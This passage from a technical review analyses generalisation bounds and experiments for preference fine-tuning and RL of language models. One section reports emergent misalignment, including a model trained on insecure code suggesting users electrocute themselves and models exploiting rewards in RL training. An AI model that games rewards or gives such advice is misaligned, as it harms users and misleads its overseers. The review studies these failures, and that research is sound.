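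DPO on separable pairs has no finite optimum, so the direction in which Adam moves the weights matters more. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) show in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam also approaches a maximum-margin solution, but one that limits the weight vector's largest coordinate instead of its length. For the pair above, gradient descent moves the weights along $(1,2)$ and Adam moves them along $(1,1)$.

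There is less generalisation theory for Adam itself. *Towards Better Generalization of Adaptive Gradient Methods* (Zhou, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) guarantees convergence to a stationary point of the population objective, but for a modified method that adds noise to the gradients. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) proves that Adam and gradient descent can reach different global optima of a small neural network's training objective, with different test errors, even with weight decay. If the objective is convex, weight decay makes the optimum unique, so both methods reach the same one.

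In practice, sensitivity to individual training examples can be small even without a proof that it must be. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after inserting one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the original run, which used the same data apart from the insertions. Training once on previously unseen documents raised their log-likelihood by only 0.022 per token relative to their held-out partners, and 89% of that effect remained after the official fine-tuning, DPO and RL stages.

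This difference is close to the average in the replacement argument, which equals the expected generalisation error. However, Banaei and colleagues inserted many documents at once and measured next-word prediction, so we can infer little from their figure about how far one preference pair can move a policy. The worst case could also be large even if the average is small.

### Sampled responses and clipped updates

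Li and colleagues average over every possible response to a prompt. PPO and GRPO sample a few and raise the probability of those that did better than expected. In Olmo 3's version of GRPO, a response's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the average reward of the eight responses to the same prompt. The contribution of each token is then

$$\min\big\{q\,A,\;\operatorname{clip}(q,\,0.8,\,1.272)\,A\big\},$$

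where $q$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. If $A$ is positive and $q$ exceeds 1.272, the gradient for that token is zero. The same happens if $A$ is negative and $q$ falls below 0.8.

Sampling alone barely affects the proof for SGA, which still works with a larger noise term if the sampled gradient is correct on average and has bounded noise. The noise can even disappear at the optimum if developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that the penalised reward, $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the same for every response to a given prompt, so every advantage is zero.

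Bias does more harm because averaging can't remove it. It can enter through the KL penalty, which GRPO subtracts as a separate term in the form that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) gives. A common estimate of it, known as k3 and used in *AReaL-TIK*, is $u - 1 - \log u$, with $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Its average equals the KL divergence, but if developers simply differentiate it on sampled responses, the average gradient belongs to a different penalty:

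$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The two policies have swapped places in the penalty, which changes the optimum. In the summary example with $\beta = 0.05$, the combined probability of all the worse responses is less than one in a hundred million under the intended penalty, but 4% under the swapped one. This swap is separate from the clipping error in Tang and colleagues' bound, which concerns the penalty's value rather than its gradient.

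Many GRPO implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, this multiplies the gradient for a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets five times the weight of one it solves half the time. The Olmo team removed this step for that reason.

Developers often multiply a gradient by an importance weight to correct for responses that came from a slightly different policy. They also cap large weights, which is called clipping, to reduce noise, but this adds bias. *RPO* (2026) gives the bias as the average of each gradient term multiplied by the part of its weight above the cap.

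For example, suppose one response in ten has a weight of 5 and the rest have 0.56, so the average is 1. A cap of 2, the value in Olmo 3's 32B run, lowers the average to 0.7 and the variance from 1.78 to 0.19. The cap reduces the mean squared error from 1.78 to 0.28 when estimating the average weight from one response, but increases it from 0.018 to 0.092 when using 100 responses.

A biased gradient makes the optimiser stop in the wrong place. If the bias has length 0.001 and the smallest positive eigenvalue is 0.01, the policy may settle as far as 0.1 from the optimum in the covered directions. With $C = 1$ and no residual, the second-order bound then limits the loss in score to 0.005. So the proof still works with a bias this small, but only if the smallest positive eigenvalue isn't much below 0.01.

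These corrections may matter little when the policy changes slowly. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing the importance correction had little effect on training stability in GRPO and two of its variants. With learning rates as low as $10^{-6}$, the importance weights may have stayed close to 1. "Stability" here means that the reward doesn't collapse during training, not that the result is insensitive to one example.

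### Training without a KL penalty

Li and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ by dividing the reward by $\beta$, so halving the penalty doubles the length of $\theta^*$ and the constants in their bounds. Without a penalty, there is usually no finite $\theta^*$, because the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses.

Even with a positive penalty, training can end far from the optimum. Tulu 3's RL stage gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and uses $\beta = 0.05$. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer would be $e^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$, times their value under the reference policy. In the run, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. Theorems about optima, or about iterates close to them, therefore don't describe this model.

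Short training seems to prevent much of the drift from the reference model that a KL penalty is meant to limit. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run without a penalty in which the measured KL divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. The Olmo team also dropped the penalty and found no over-optimisation or instability. The Tulu team, however, found that weaker penalties let the policy move further and that its average score across evaluations usually fell. Any guarantee for such runs has to depend on how far and how long the optimiser moves.

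### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

Features are fixed in Li and colleagues' policies, while a language model changes its internal representations as it trains. For small changes, though, the model behaves approximately linearly. If training starts at $\theta_0$, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \big\langle\theta-\theta_0,\;\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

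Rescaling the probabilities makes this a log-linear policy whose features are the initial gradients. It is the most natural way to connect the theorems to a real model. It also captures some effects that last-layer features miss. For example, when a model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", a change in the prompt's embedding made "Yes" more likely.

However, a seven-billion-parameter model then has seven billion features. Eight sampled responses to each prompt provide at most seven independent feature differences, so Olmo 3's 1,400 batches of 64 prompts cover at most about 630,000 directions, or 0.009% of the total. Feature coverage is plausible only if new prompts use almost no other directions. The true reward must also be linear in the initial gradients, although nobody designed it that way.

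*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested the linear approximation by comparing ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a small language model, with a linear model built from RoBERTa's initial gradients, on 14 tasks with few training examples. The linear model often behaved like the fine-tuned model when the prompt presented a task as filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa had learned to do in pretraining. Without such a prompt, the linear model described fine-tuning poorly.

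Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found clearer departures from linearity in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then tested its linear approximation with the same fine-tuned parameters. Accuracy dropped noticeably, so fine-tuning had changed the model in ways the linear approximation missed. Neither experiment involved preference training.

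Learning rates give a rough idea of where the linear approximation is more plausible. If no parameter moves by more than the learning rate at each step, the DPO stage of Olmo 3's 7B Think model can change each parameter by at most about 0.00005 in total. The RL stage can change each by up to 0.0014, about 30 times as much. But small changes to billions of parameters can add up to a large change in output, so these limits can't prove that either stage is linear.

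### Large steps and the edge of stability

Li and colleagues choose a step size $\eta$ small enough that every full-gradient step raises the objective. How small it must be depends on the curvature. Gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction with curvature $s$ by $1-\eta s$, so if $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the error changes sign at every step and grows.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks often train right at this limit. The largest curvature usually rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern. For Adam with $b_1 = 0.9$, the limit on the curvature, measured after Adam's rescaling,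 is $38/\eta$.

This "stability" concerns whether the steps of one run grow out of control, while uniform stability compares runs on different datasets. A network can settle at the edge of stability and still be very sensitive to one training example. But Li and colleagues' derivation fails at the edge, because it adds up guaranteed gains from every step. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* that training usually doesn't diverge there because the growing oscillations push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature. Their analysis doesn't bound the effect of replacing a training example.

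Log-linear policies can be trained with larger steps than those in the published proof. Each step multiplies the error by $I - \eta V_S(\theta_t)$, and no eigenvalue of $V_S$ exceeds $C^2$. Any constant step size $\eta$ below $2/C^2$ therefore shrinks the covered error, even if the objective's curvature is above $2/\eta$. With $C = 1$ and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01, a step size of 1 reduces the error a hundredfold in about 460 steps, compared with 11,500 for the published step size of 0.04. This argument doesn't extend to real networks, because their error doesn't follow the same multiplication rule.

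The edge of stability may matter less for preference tuning than for training from scratch. The 2021 experiments used the full training set at each step, and training on random batches usually keeps curvature lower. A fine-tuning run of 2,000 small steps might also end before curvature reaches the limit.

### Small gradients far from the optimum

The contraction argument works only if the feature variance isn't too small, and a nearly certain policy has almost none. Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response, with a feature difference of length 1, and the reference policy favours the wrong one at odds of a million to one. The variance in the covered direction is the product of the two probabilities, about $10^{-6}$.

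Suppose the right answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$. After dividing by $\beta$, the reward difference is 20, and the best policy gives the right answer 99.8% of the time. But the gradient at the reference policy is $10^{-6}\times20 = 0.00002$. A policy very close to the best one can have a gradient of the same length, even though its shortfall in the objective is about 60 million times smaller than the reference policy's.

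Lemma 6 remains true here because it divides the gradient by the variance, which gives back the full distance of 20. But Li and colleagues treat the smallest variance as a constant when they state their rates, so the rates don't show this problem. The rule for choosing the final iterate can also fail. The gradient at first grows as gradient ascent slowly makes the right answer more likely, so if training stops early, the rule selects the first iterate because it has the smallest gradient. Even with steps of size 1, leaving this flat region takes about 50,000 steps.

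Adam rescales small gradients, so it could move much faster if the gradients were exact. But training estimates them from sampled responses. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, a group of eight includes a right answer only about eight times in a million. When all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and Adam has nothing to rescale. Even at a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no correct answer. The Olmo team filters out groups whose rewards are all the same, which saves computation but can't teach the model to solve those prompts.

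Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. A prompt's expected gradient is small whenever the reward varies little across the model's own responses, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. They found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reinforcement learning improved the reward on those prompts less than supervised fine-tuning did. Changing the learning rate or sampling temperature didn't solve the problem. Starting with a short period of supervised fine-tuning helped much more, sometimes with as few as 1% of the inputs.

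The reward model also affects this variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives similar scores to the responses the policy usually generates. A less accurate model that separates those responses more clearly can increase the true reward faster. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy being trained.

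As with a model left untrained, uniform stability can't detect this failure.

### Which proofs survive

| Assumption | Practice | Does a proof survive? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | Adam or AdamW | Partly: Lemma 6 still applies, but keeping the parameters bounded needs a new proof | Banaei and colleagues measured a small average effect of single documents, in pretraining |
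| Exact average over responses | A few sampled responses | Yes, if the gradient is unbiased and its noise bounded | At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight give no signal |
| Gradient of the stated objective | Clipping, older responses, altered KL gradients | Only up to an error that depends on the bias | Removing importance corrections changed training stability little |
| Positive KL penalty and a nearby optimum | No penalty, or an optimum far out of reach | No useful bound | The Olmo team saw no harm from dropping the penalty; the Tulu team usually saw lower scores after larger moves |
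| Fixed features | Training changes the features | Approximately, while the model stays nearly linear | Mixed results for RoBERTa; clear departures for CLIP |
| Small steps | Learning rates chosen by trial | Yes for log-linear policies with steps below $2/C^2$; not for networks in general | Networks trained from scratch often reach the edge of stability |
| Feature variance well above zero | Near-certain responses | Formally, but the bound becomes useless | Gradients vanished on many prompts in three of seven datasets |
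| Iterate with the smallest gradient | Last or best-scoring checkpoint | Yes: by contraction for the last iterate of a log-linear policy, by fresh test prompts for the best-scoring one | The Tulu team chose RL checkpoints by evaluation score |

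## What do experiments show after preference fine-tuning?

Training on preferences from one domain can improve answers in another. But most experiments compare complete training recipes, so it is hard to separate the optimiser's effect from the effects of the loss and the data.

### Preferences from Reddit, prompts from the news

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In the summarisation test, the models were trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then asked to summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against a human-written one. The table gives Llama's win rates (SFT is supervised fine-tuning).

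| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Each kind of preference training raised the win rate on news by 22 to 24 points over SFT alone. Rafailov and colleagues' news test had no SFT-only baseline, so this result is better evidence that training on preferences about Reddit summaries improves performance on news.

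DPO's win rate is 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO's is only 4 points lower. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, but the three methods finish within two points of one another on news. DPO's difference is larger because DPO does much better on Reddit, and Llama already had a 29-point difference before any training. A small difference can also mean that training achieved little, just as an untrained policy has no generalisation error.

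Their question-answering test shows this more clearly. The training preferences came from a Reddit forum for engineers, and the new prompts came from one about cooking. Llama's win rates hardly fell on the cooking questions, but training had hardly changed them. On those questions, the untrained model won 61.4% of comparisons, the SFT model 60.1% and the DPO model 61.5%. When the judge also penalised answers in the wrong style for the forum, such as explaining how to roast a turkey the way an engineer would, the DPO model's win rate dropped to 57.6%.

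The safety test used preferences about answers to cybercrime prompts for training and prompts about violence for testing. An automated moderation tool left 48% of OLMo's answers to the violence prompts unflagged before training, 58% after DPO and 76% after KTO, which learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs. The choice of loss therefore made an 18-point difference with the same underlying judgements.

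DPO could also partly undo earlier safety training. After SFT on a larger model's answers to the violence prompts, OLMo scored 96% on those prompts. Adding DPO, with the larger model's answers as the preferred ones, lowered the score to 63%. KTO and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss) kept it above 95%. The drop under DPO resembles likelihood displacement, though only the response probabilities could confirm that.

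Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an earlier version of the Reddit-to-news experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 64,000 comparisons and PPO. RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news, but the performance of both methods fell by a similar amount when the prompts changed. In a separate test of instruction following, RLHF held up much better than SFT when each prompt contained several steps. When the prompts changed less, the two methods' win rates against reference answers fell about equally, but RLHF's advantage in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 points. Which method generalises better therefore depends partly on the measure.

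Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In summarisation, it did better than RLHF on both Reddit posts and news. Best-of-16 never updates the policy, so preferences can improve answers in a new domain without gradient ascent on the policy. It remains to be explained why a reward model trained on Reddit summaries could also score news summaries well.

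### Answers unlike those that people compared

The reward model in that experiment matched people's preferences on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Best-of-16's performance also fell about as much as SFT's when the prompts changed. Kirk and colleagues infer that the SFT model caused the whole drop, because a weaker reward model would have made the drop larger. But best-of-16 tests the reward model only on answers that the SFT model would write anyway. In the over-optimisation experiments, reward models failed on the more unusual answers that a policy moves towards during training.

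The policy's answers also become more alike. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post, the summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. Some of this follows from the objective. In the summary example, the chance that two independent samples are both the good summary is 4% under the reference policy and 42% under the best policy.

Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety. If the explanation above were complete, a stronger penalty should have restored some variety, because it moves the optimum back towards the reference policy. The result suggests that these policies weren't close to the exact optimum that theorems often describe.

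Preferences that favour a single source can narrow the answers much further. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model summarise news articles and labelled its summaries as preferred to the human ones. Training on these pairs raised Llama's DPO win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. On the study's variety scale, 0 means that all 16 summaries of an article have nearly the same meaning. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO, both on Reddit data, but only 0.07 to 0.08 when DPO and similar methods used the larger model's summaries. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25.

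About 10% of the new summaries followed one template, which opens with "The article discusses". The larger model used it at almost the same rate, while people used it in about 0.2% of their summaries. Each summary reads well by itself, so the model transfers well by the usual measure, in which a judge sees one summary at a time and doesn't penalise the repetition.

### Is reinforcement learning better than imitation?

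Much of the recent evidence about new tasks comes from training with rewards for correct answers rather than preferences. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right.

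After some initial SFT, Chu and colleagues trained the model further using either more SFT or PPO with a reward for correct outcomes. The table gives success rates under the new rules for the card game, and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
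| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL's gains are modest, especially in the card game. Most of the contrast comes from the damage that further SFT did.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this damage and traced it to the training prompts. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training the commands were always Up, Down, Left and Right. When the test prompt renamed them, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, the SFT model's success rate fell to zero. The model could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old names. Its success rate was 93% when Lin and colleagues scored its answers by the old commands.

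They then replaced the four commands with random words in every training example, so the model had to read the prompt to learn what each word meant. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with a range across three sets of new names.

| Training | Original names | New names | New names, scored by the old commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 0% |
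| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 55–76% | 0% |

Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but adding worked reasoning did. On the hardest puzzles, SFT with both changes succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for RL.

The worked reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL, although they describe this recipe as purely supervised. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

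In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons gave RL far more data than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an RL method, which raised its average score on general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse on those tasks, but GRPO had used eight solutions per problem, both right and wrong.

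Training with SFT on as many correct solutions as GRPO had found, about 39,000, closed most of the gap between the two methods. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match GRPO's total, closed the rest. SFT outperformed RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. As in the Sokoban experiment, the best data for imitation came mostly from a model already trained with RL.

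Part of SFT's original deficit may also come from the format of its answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model that learned from the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, while the RL model scored 45.7%. The 1.1% score is far below chance, which suggests that the grader often couldn't find an answer in the expected form.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data. It studies models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap in generalisation.

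### Separating the ingredients

SFT and RL differ in their loss, the source of their training answers and often whether they use a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated some of these differences by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods. GRPO and a simpler method trained the model on its own current answers (on-policy data), but the simpler method ignored wrong answers. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, used fixed answers from elsewhere, and SimPO used wrong answers as well as right ones.

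The two on-policy methods preserved the model's earlier skills better for the same gain in science. It made little difference whether a method used wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, which differs somewhat from generalising to new prompts but still concerns behaviour that the training data didn't cover.

None of their RL runs had a KL penalty, yet the on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting policy $\pi_0$. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and $\pi_0$ gives right answers a total probability of $p$. Let $q^*$ be $\pi_0$ restricted to the right answers and rescaled, so $q^*(y) = \pi_0(y)/p$. Any policy $q$ that is always right then satisfies

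$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the always-correct policy closest to $\pi_0$. Sampling answers from the model and keeping the correct ones produces exactly this distribution. Suppose the model gives one correct wording 20% of the time, another correct wording 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Then $q^*$ uses the two wordings 80% and 20% of the time, and its divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. Imitating a teacher who always uses the rarer wording gives a divergence of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$.

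Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods converge to the always-right policy closest to $\pi_0$ among those the model can represent. Their argument treats training as a series of projections that alternate between reweighting the answers by reward and refitting the policy. Plain gradient ascent only approximates this procedure. If each answer has its own score, the gradient for a right answer is proportional to its current probability, so the more common wording gains faster. In the example, one step of size 1 increases the ratio between the two wordings from 4 to about 4.5, and the ratio keeps growing. Even if the rarer wording disappeared, the divergence would be only $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The policy would not be the closest possible to $\pi_0$, but it would still be much closer than after imitating the teacher.

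The policy also forgot more the further it moved on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. In a small image-classification problem, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and RL. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58% in the image problem. This is a difficulty for stability proofs that measure the distance between two runs' parameters, because a large change in parameters can have little effect on behaviour.

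A further experiment suggests that SFT and RL have different effects mainly because they teach the model to give different answers. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In the image problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting policy, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

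The evidence on explicit KL penalties is weaker. Lin and colleagues added either a KL penalty or a penalty on parameter changes to SFT. Both methods did better than plain SFT on renamed commands, but varied prompts helped more, and the penalties sometimes lowered performance on the original task and on harder puzzles. These results and Kirk and colleagues' result on variety suggest that an explicit penalty is a poor substitute for suitable data.

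Experiments on the loss itself give conflicting results. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compares DPO and SFT in a model that handles images and text, using equal amounts of data and DPO's preferred answers as the SFT examples. SFT learned the training format faster, but DPO did better on answer formats that were absent from training, and its advantage grew with more steps. A combination of the two losses did best. DPO also used the rejected answers, so the two methods didn't have quite the same information. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, SimPO also used wrong answers but caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

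None of these comparisons changes only the optimiser. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, although it uses narrow fine-tuning that makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. The researchers varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach a different solution that fitted the same data but did less harm elsewhere. They found no strong examples of clearly better behaviour among runs with similar or lower training loss. The optimiser's path therefore doesn't seem to have determined how the model generalised, at least in that case.

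Larger changes to the training path can greatly affect the result. When Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on news summaries and then on Reddit summaries, its win rate on news was 56.4%, compared with 35.2% in the reverse order. But these runs finished one domain before starting the other, whereas SGA mixes the examples at random.

### Behaviour that nobody rated

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour far beyond the training examples. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, after they trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested that users electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in several families of models by training them on bad advice in various fields.

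Misalignment that spreads beyond the training domain is easy to mismeasure. Early studies used at most a few dozen questions, and their results depended on the choice of judge and threshold. A model that has simply become less capable can also look misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same domain as the training data.

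Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. But each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so the tests can't show how much these patterns vary with the random seed.

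All 13 datasets used supervised examples. Domingues and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed the same spread at Anthropic after models learned, through reinforcement learning, to exploit rewards in production training environments. That experiment used rewards rather than pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

This work doesn't show how often preference training has the same effect. The closest results for DPO are mixed. Training on English preferences about toxicity made a model less toxic in 17 languages, but training on a dataset meant to teach refusals made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often.

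Researchers disagree about why narrow training affects behaviour so broadly. Some attribute it to a "misaligned persona" that the model acquired in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthens. Others point to the intent that the training examples imply, or to properties of the training process. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on a test prompt, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions.

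That overlap fits the step-by-step analysis of DPO, in which an update on one prompt affects another to the extent that the model represents them similarly. Stability explains much less here. If replacing one insecure program hardly changes the trained model, the model will write insecure code on new programming prompts about as often as on the training prompts. It will also give harmful advice elsewhere whichever programs were in the sample, so a stable procedure can reliably produce emergent misalignment.

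### Has anyone tested the stability account?

To test the bound from Li and colleagues on a language model, researchers would have to score a policy on its training prompts and on new prompts from the same distribution, using the same reward and KL penalty. None of the experiments above does this. They report win rates, accuracy or safety scores, usually on prompts from a different distribution, where the bound doesn't apply. Li and colleagues varied the number of prompts and steps in simulations, but didn't use a language model.

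Sampling error alone can make the difference fall as $n^{-1/2}$, so the most obvious test, training on more prompts and checking for that curve, would prove less than it seems to. Suppose a policy's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the policy never trained on the prompts, its average over 100 of them typically differs from its population average by about 0.04, and its average over 10,000 by about 0.004.

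To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to repeat the run on many random sets of prompts and average the signed differences, so that the sampling errors cancel. With 10,000 prompts per run, they would need around 100 runs to measure an average difference of 0.005 to within about 10%. The difference could fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$ without contradicting the theorem, which gives only an upper bound.

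In the closest experiment on preference data, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their training on the larger model's news summaries with only a tenth of the data. The news articles in this experiment are new prompts from the training distribution.

| Method | Win rate on news, all the data | Win rate on news, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| DPO | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| KTO | 83.0% | 84.4% |
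| ORPO | 82.4% | 82.6% |

If a shortfall shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, using a tenth of the data makes it 3.2 times as large. DPO's 1.4-point drop would then mean that limited data lowered its win rate by only about 0.7 points with the full set. The other methods show no drop. The full set may therefore have been well past the size at which more data helps, and something other than the amount of data probably keeps DPO at 78.5%. However, a win rate against human summaries only roughly measures the regularised objective, and two dataset sizes aren't enough to fit a curve.

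Varying the number of training steps would be a sharper test, because the bounds from Hardt and colleagues get worse with longer training, while Li and colleagues' bound improves. The relevant evidence so far concerns performance on new prompts. In the experiments by Barla and colleagues, DPO's win rate rose and then fell over several epochs. In the Sokoban experiment, the SFT model at first used the renamed commands and then stopped. Neither result settles the matter, because a policy's scores on new prompts and training prompts can fall equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

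A direct test would score saved checkpoints on both the training prompts and new prompts. In a run with only one pass over the data, researchers would have to rescore the training prompts at the end. The reward recorded for each prompt during training comes from a policy that had not yet learned from that prompt, so it is effectively a score on a new prompt.

Researchers could also replace one prompt and train again, as Hardt and colleagues did with image classifiers and a small language model. The closest recent result for a large language model, from Banaei and colleagues, involved adding thousands of documents to pretraining. For preference training, the experiment would need a control pair of runs on identical data, because randomly sampled answers can make even those runs differ. By the replacement argument, the average effect of replacing a prompt equals the expected generalisation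 error, so measuring that error directly would take less compute. Replacing prompts is more useful for checking whether a few unusual examples have much larger effects than the rest, which an average would hide.

The evidence is most suggestive for feature coverage, although it comes from supervised training. The failure in Sokoban looks like the result of a feature direction missing from the training data. Suppose a log-linear policy chooses between the old command "Up" and its new name "1". Let the feature difference between the two answers be $(1, 0)$ on the original prompts and $(1, 1)$ on prompts that rename the commands. The second feature records the renaming. Let $\theta^* = (3, -6)$, so the ideal policy raises the log-odds of "Up" by 3 on the original prompts and lowers them by 3 on the renamed ones.

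If the starting model already prefers "1" on renamed prompts, at odds of 2.7 to 1, training only on the original prompts moves the parameters to $(3, 0)$, because nothing in the data involves the second feature. The log-odds of "Up" on a renamed prompt then rise by 3, and the model prefers "Up", the wrong command, at odds of 7.4 to 1. Training on both kinds of prompt instead moves the parameters to $(3, -6)$, and the model prefers "1" on renamed prompts at odds of 55 to 1. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that could follow renamed commands at first. It lost the ability during training on fixed prompts and kept it when the prompts varied.

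Hou and colleagues measured a different kind of coverage by having a language model label the methods in each training solution. They found 138 methods, many of them rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on general reasoning tasks and solved more questions with them.

This supports the broad idea that training must cover what new prompts will require, but it doesn't fit the theorem's sample size. Hou and colleagues kept the problems largely the same and added solutions, whereas in Li and colleagues' setting, extra responses to the same prompt can't help because the objective already averages over every possible response.
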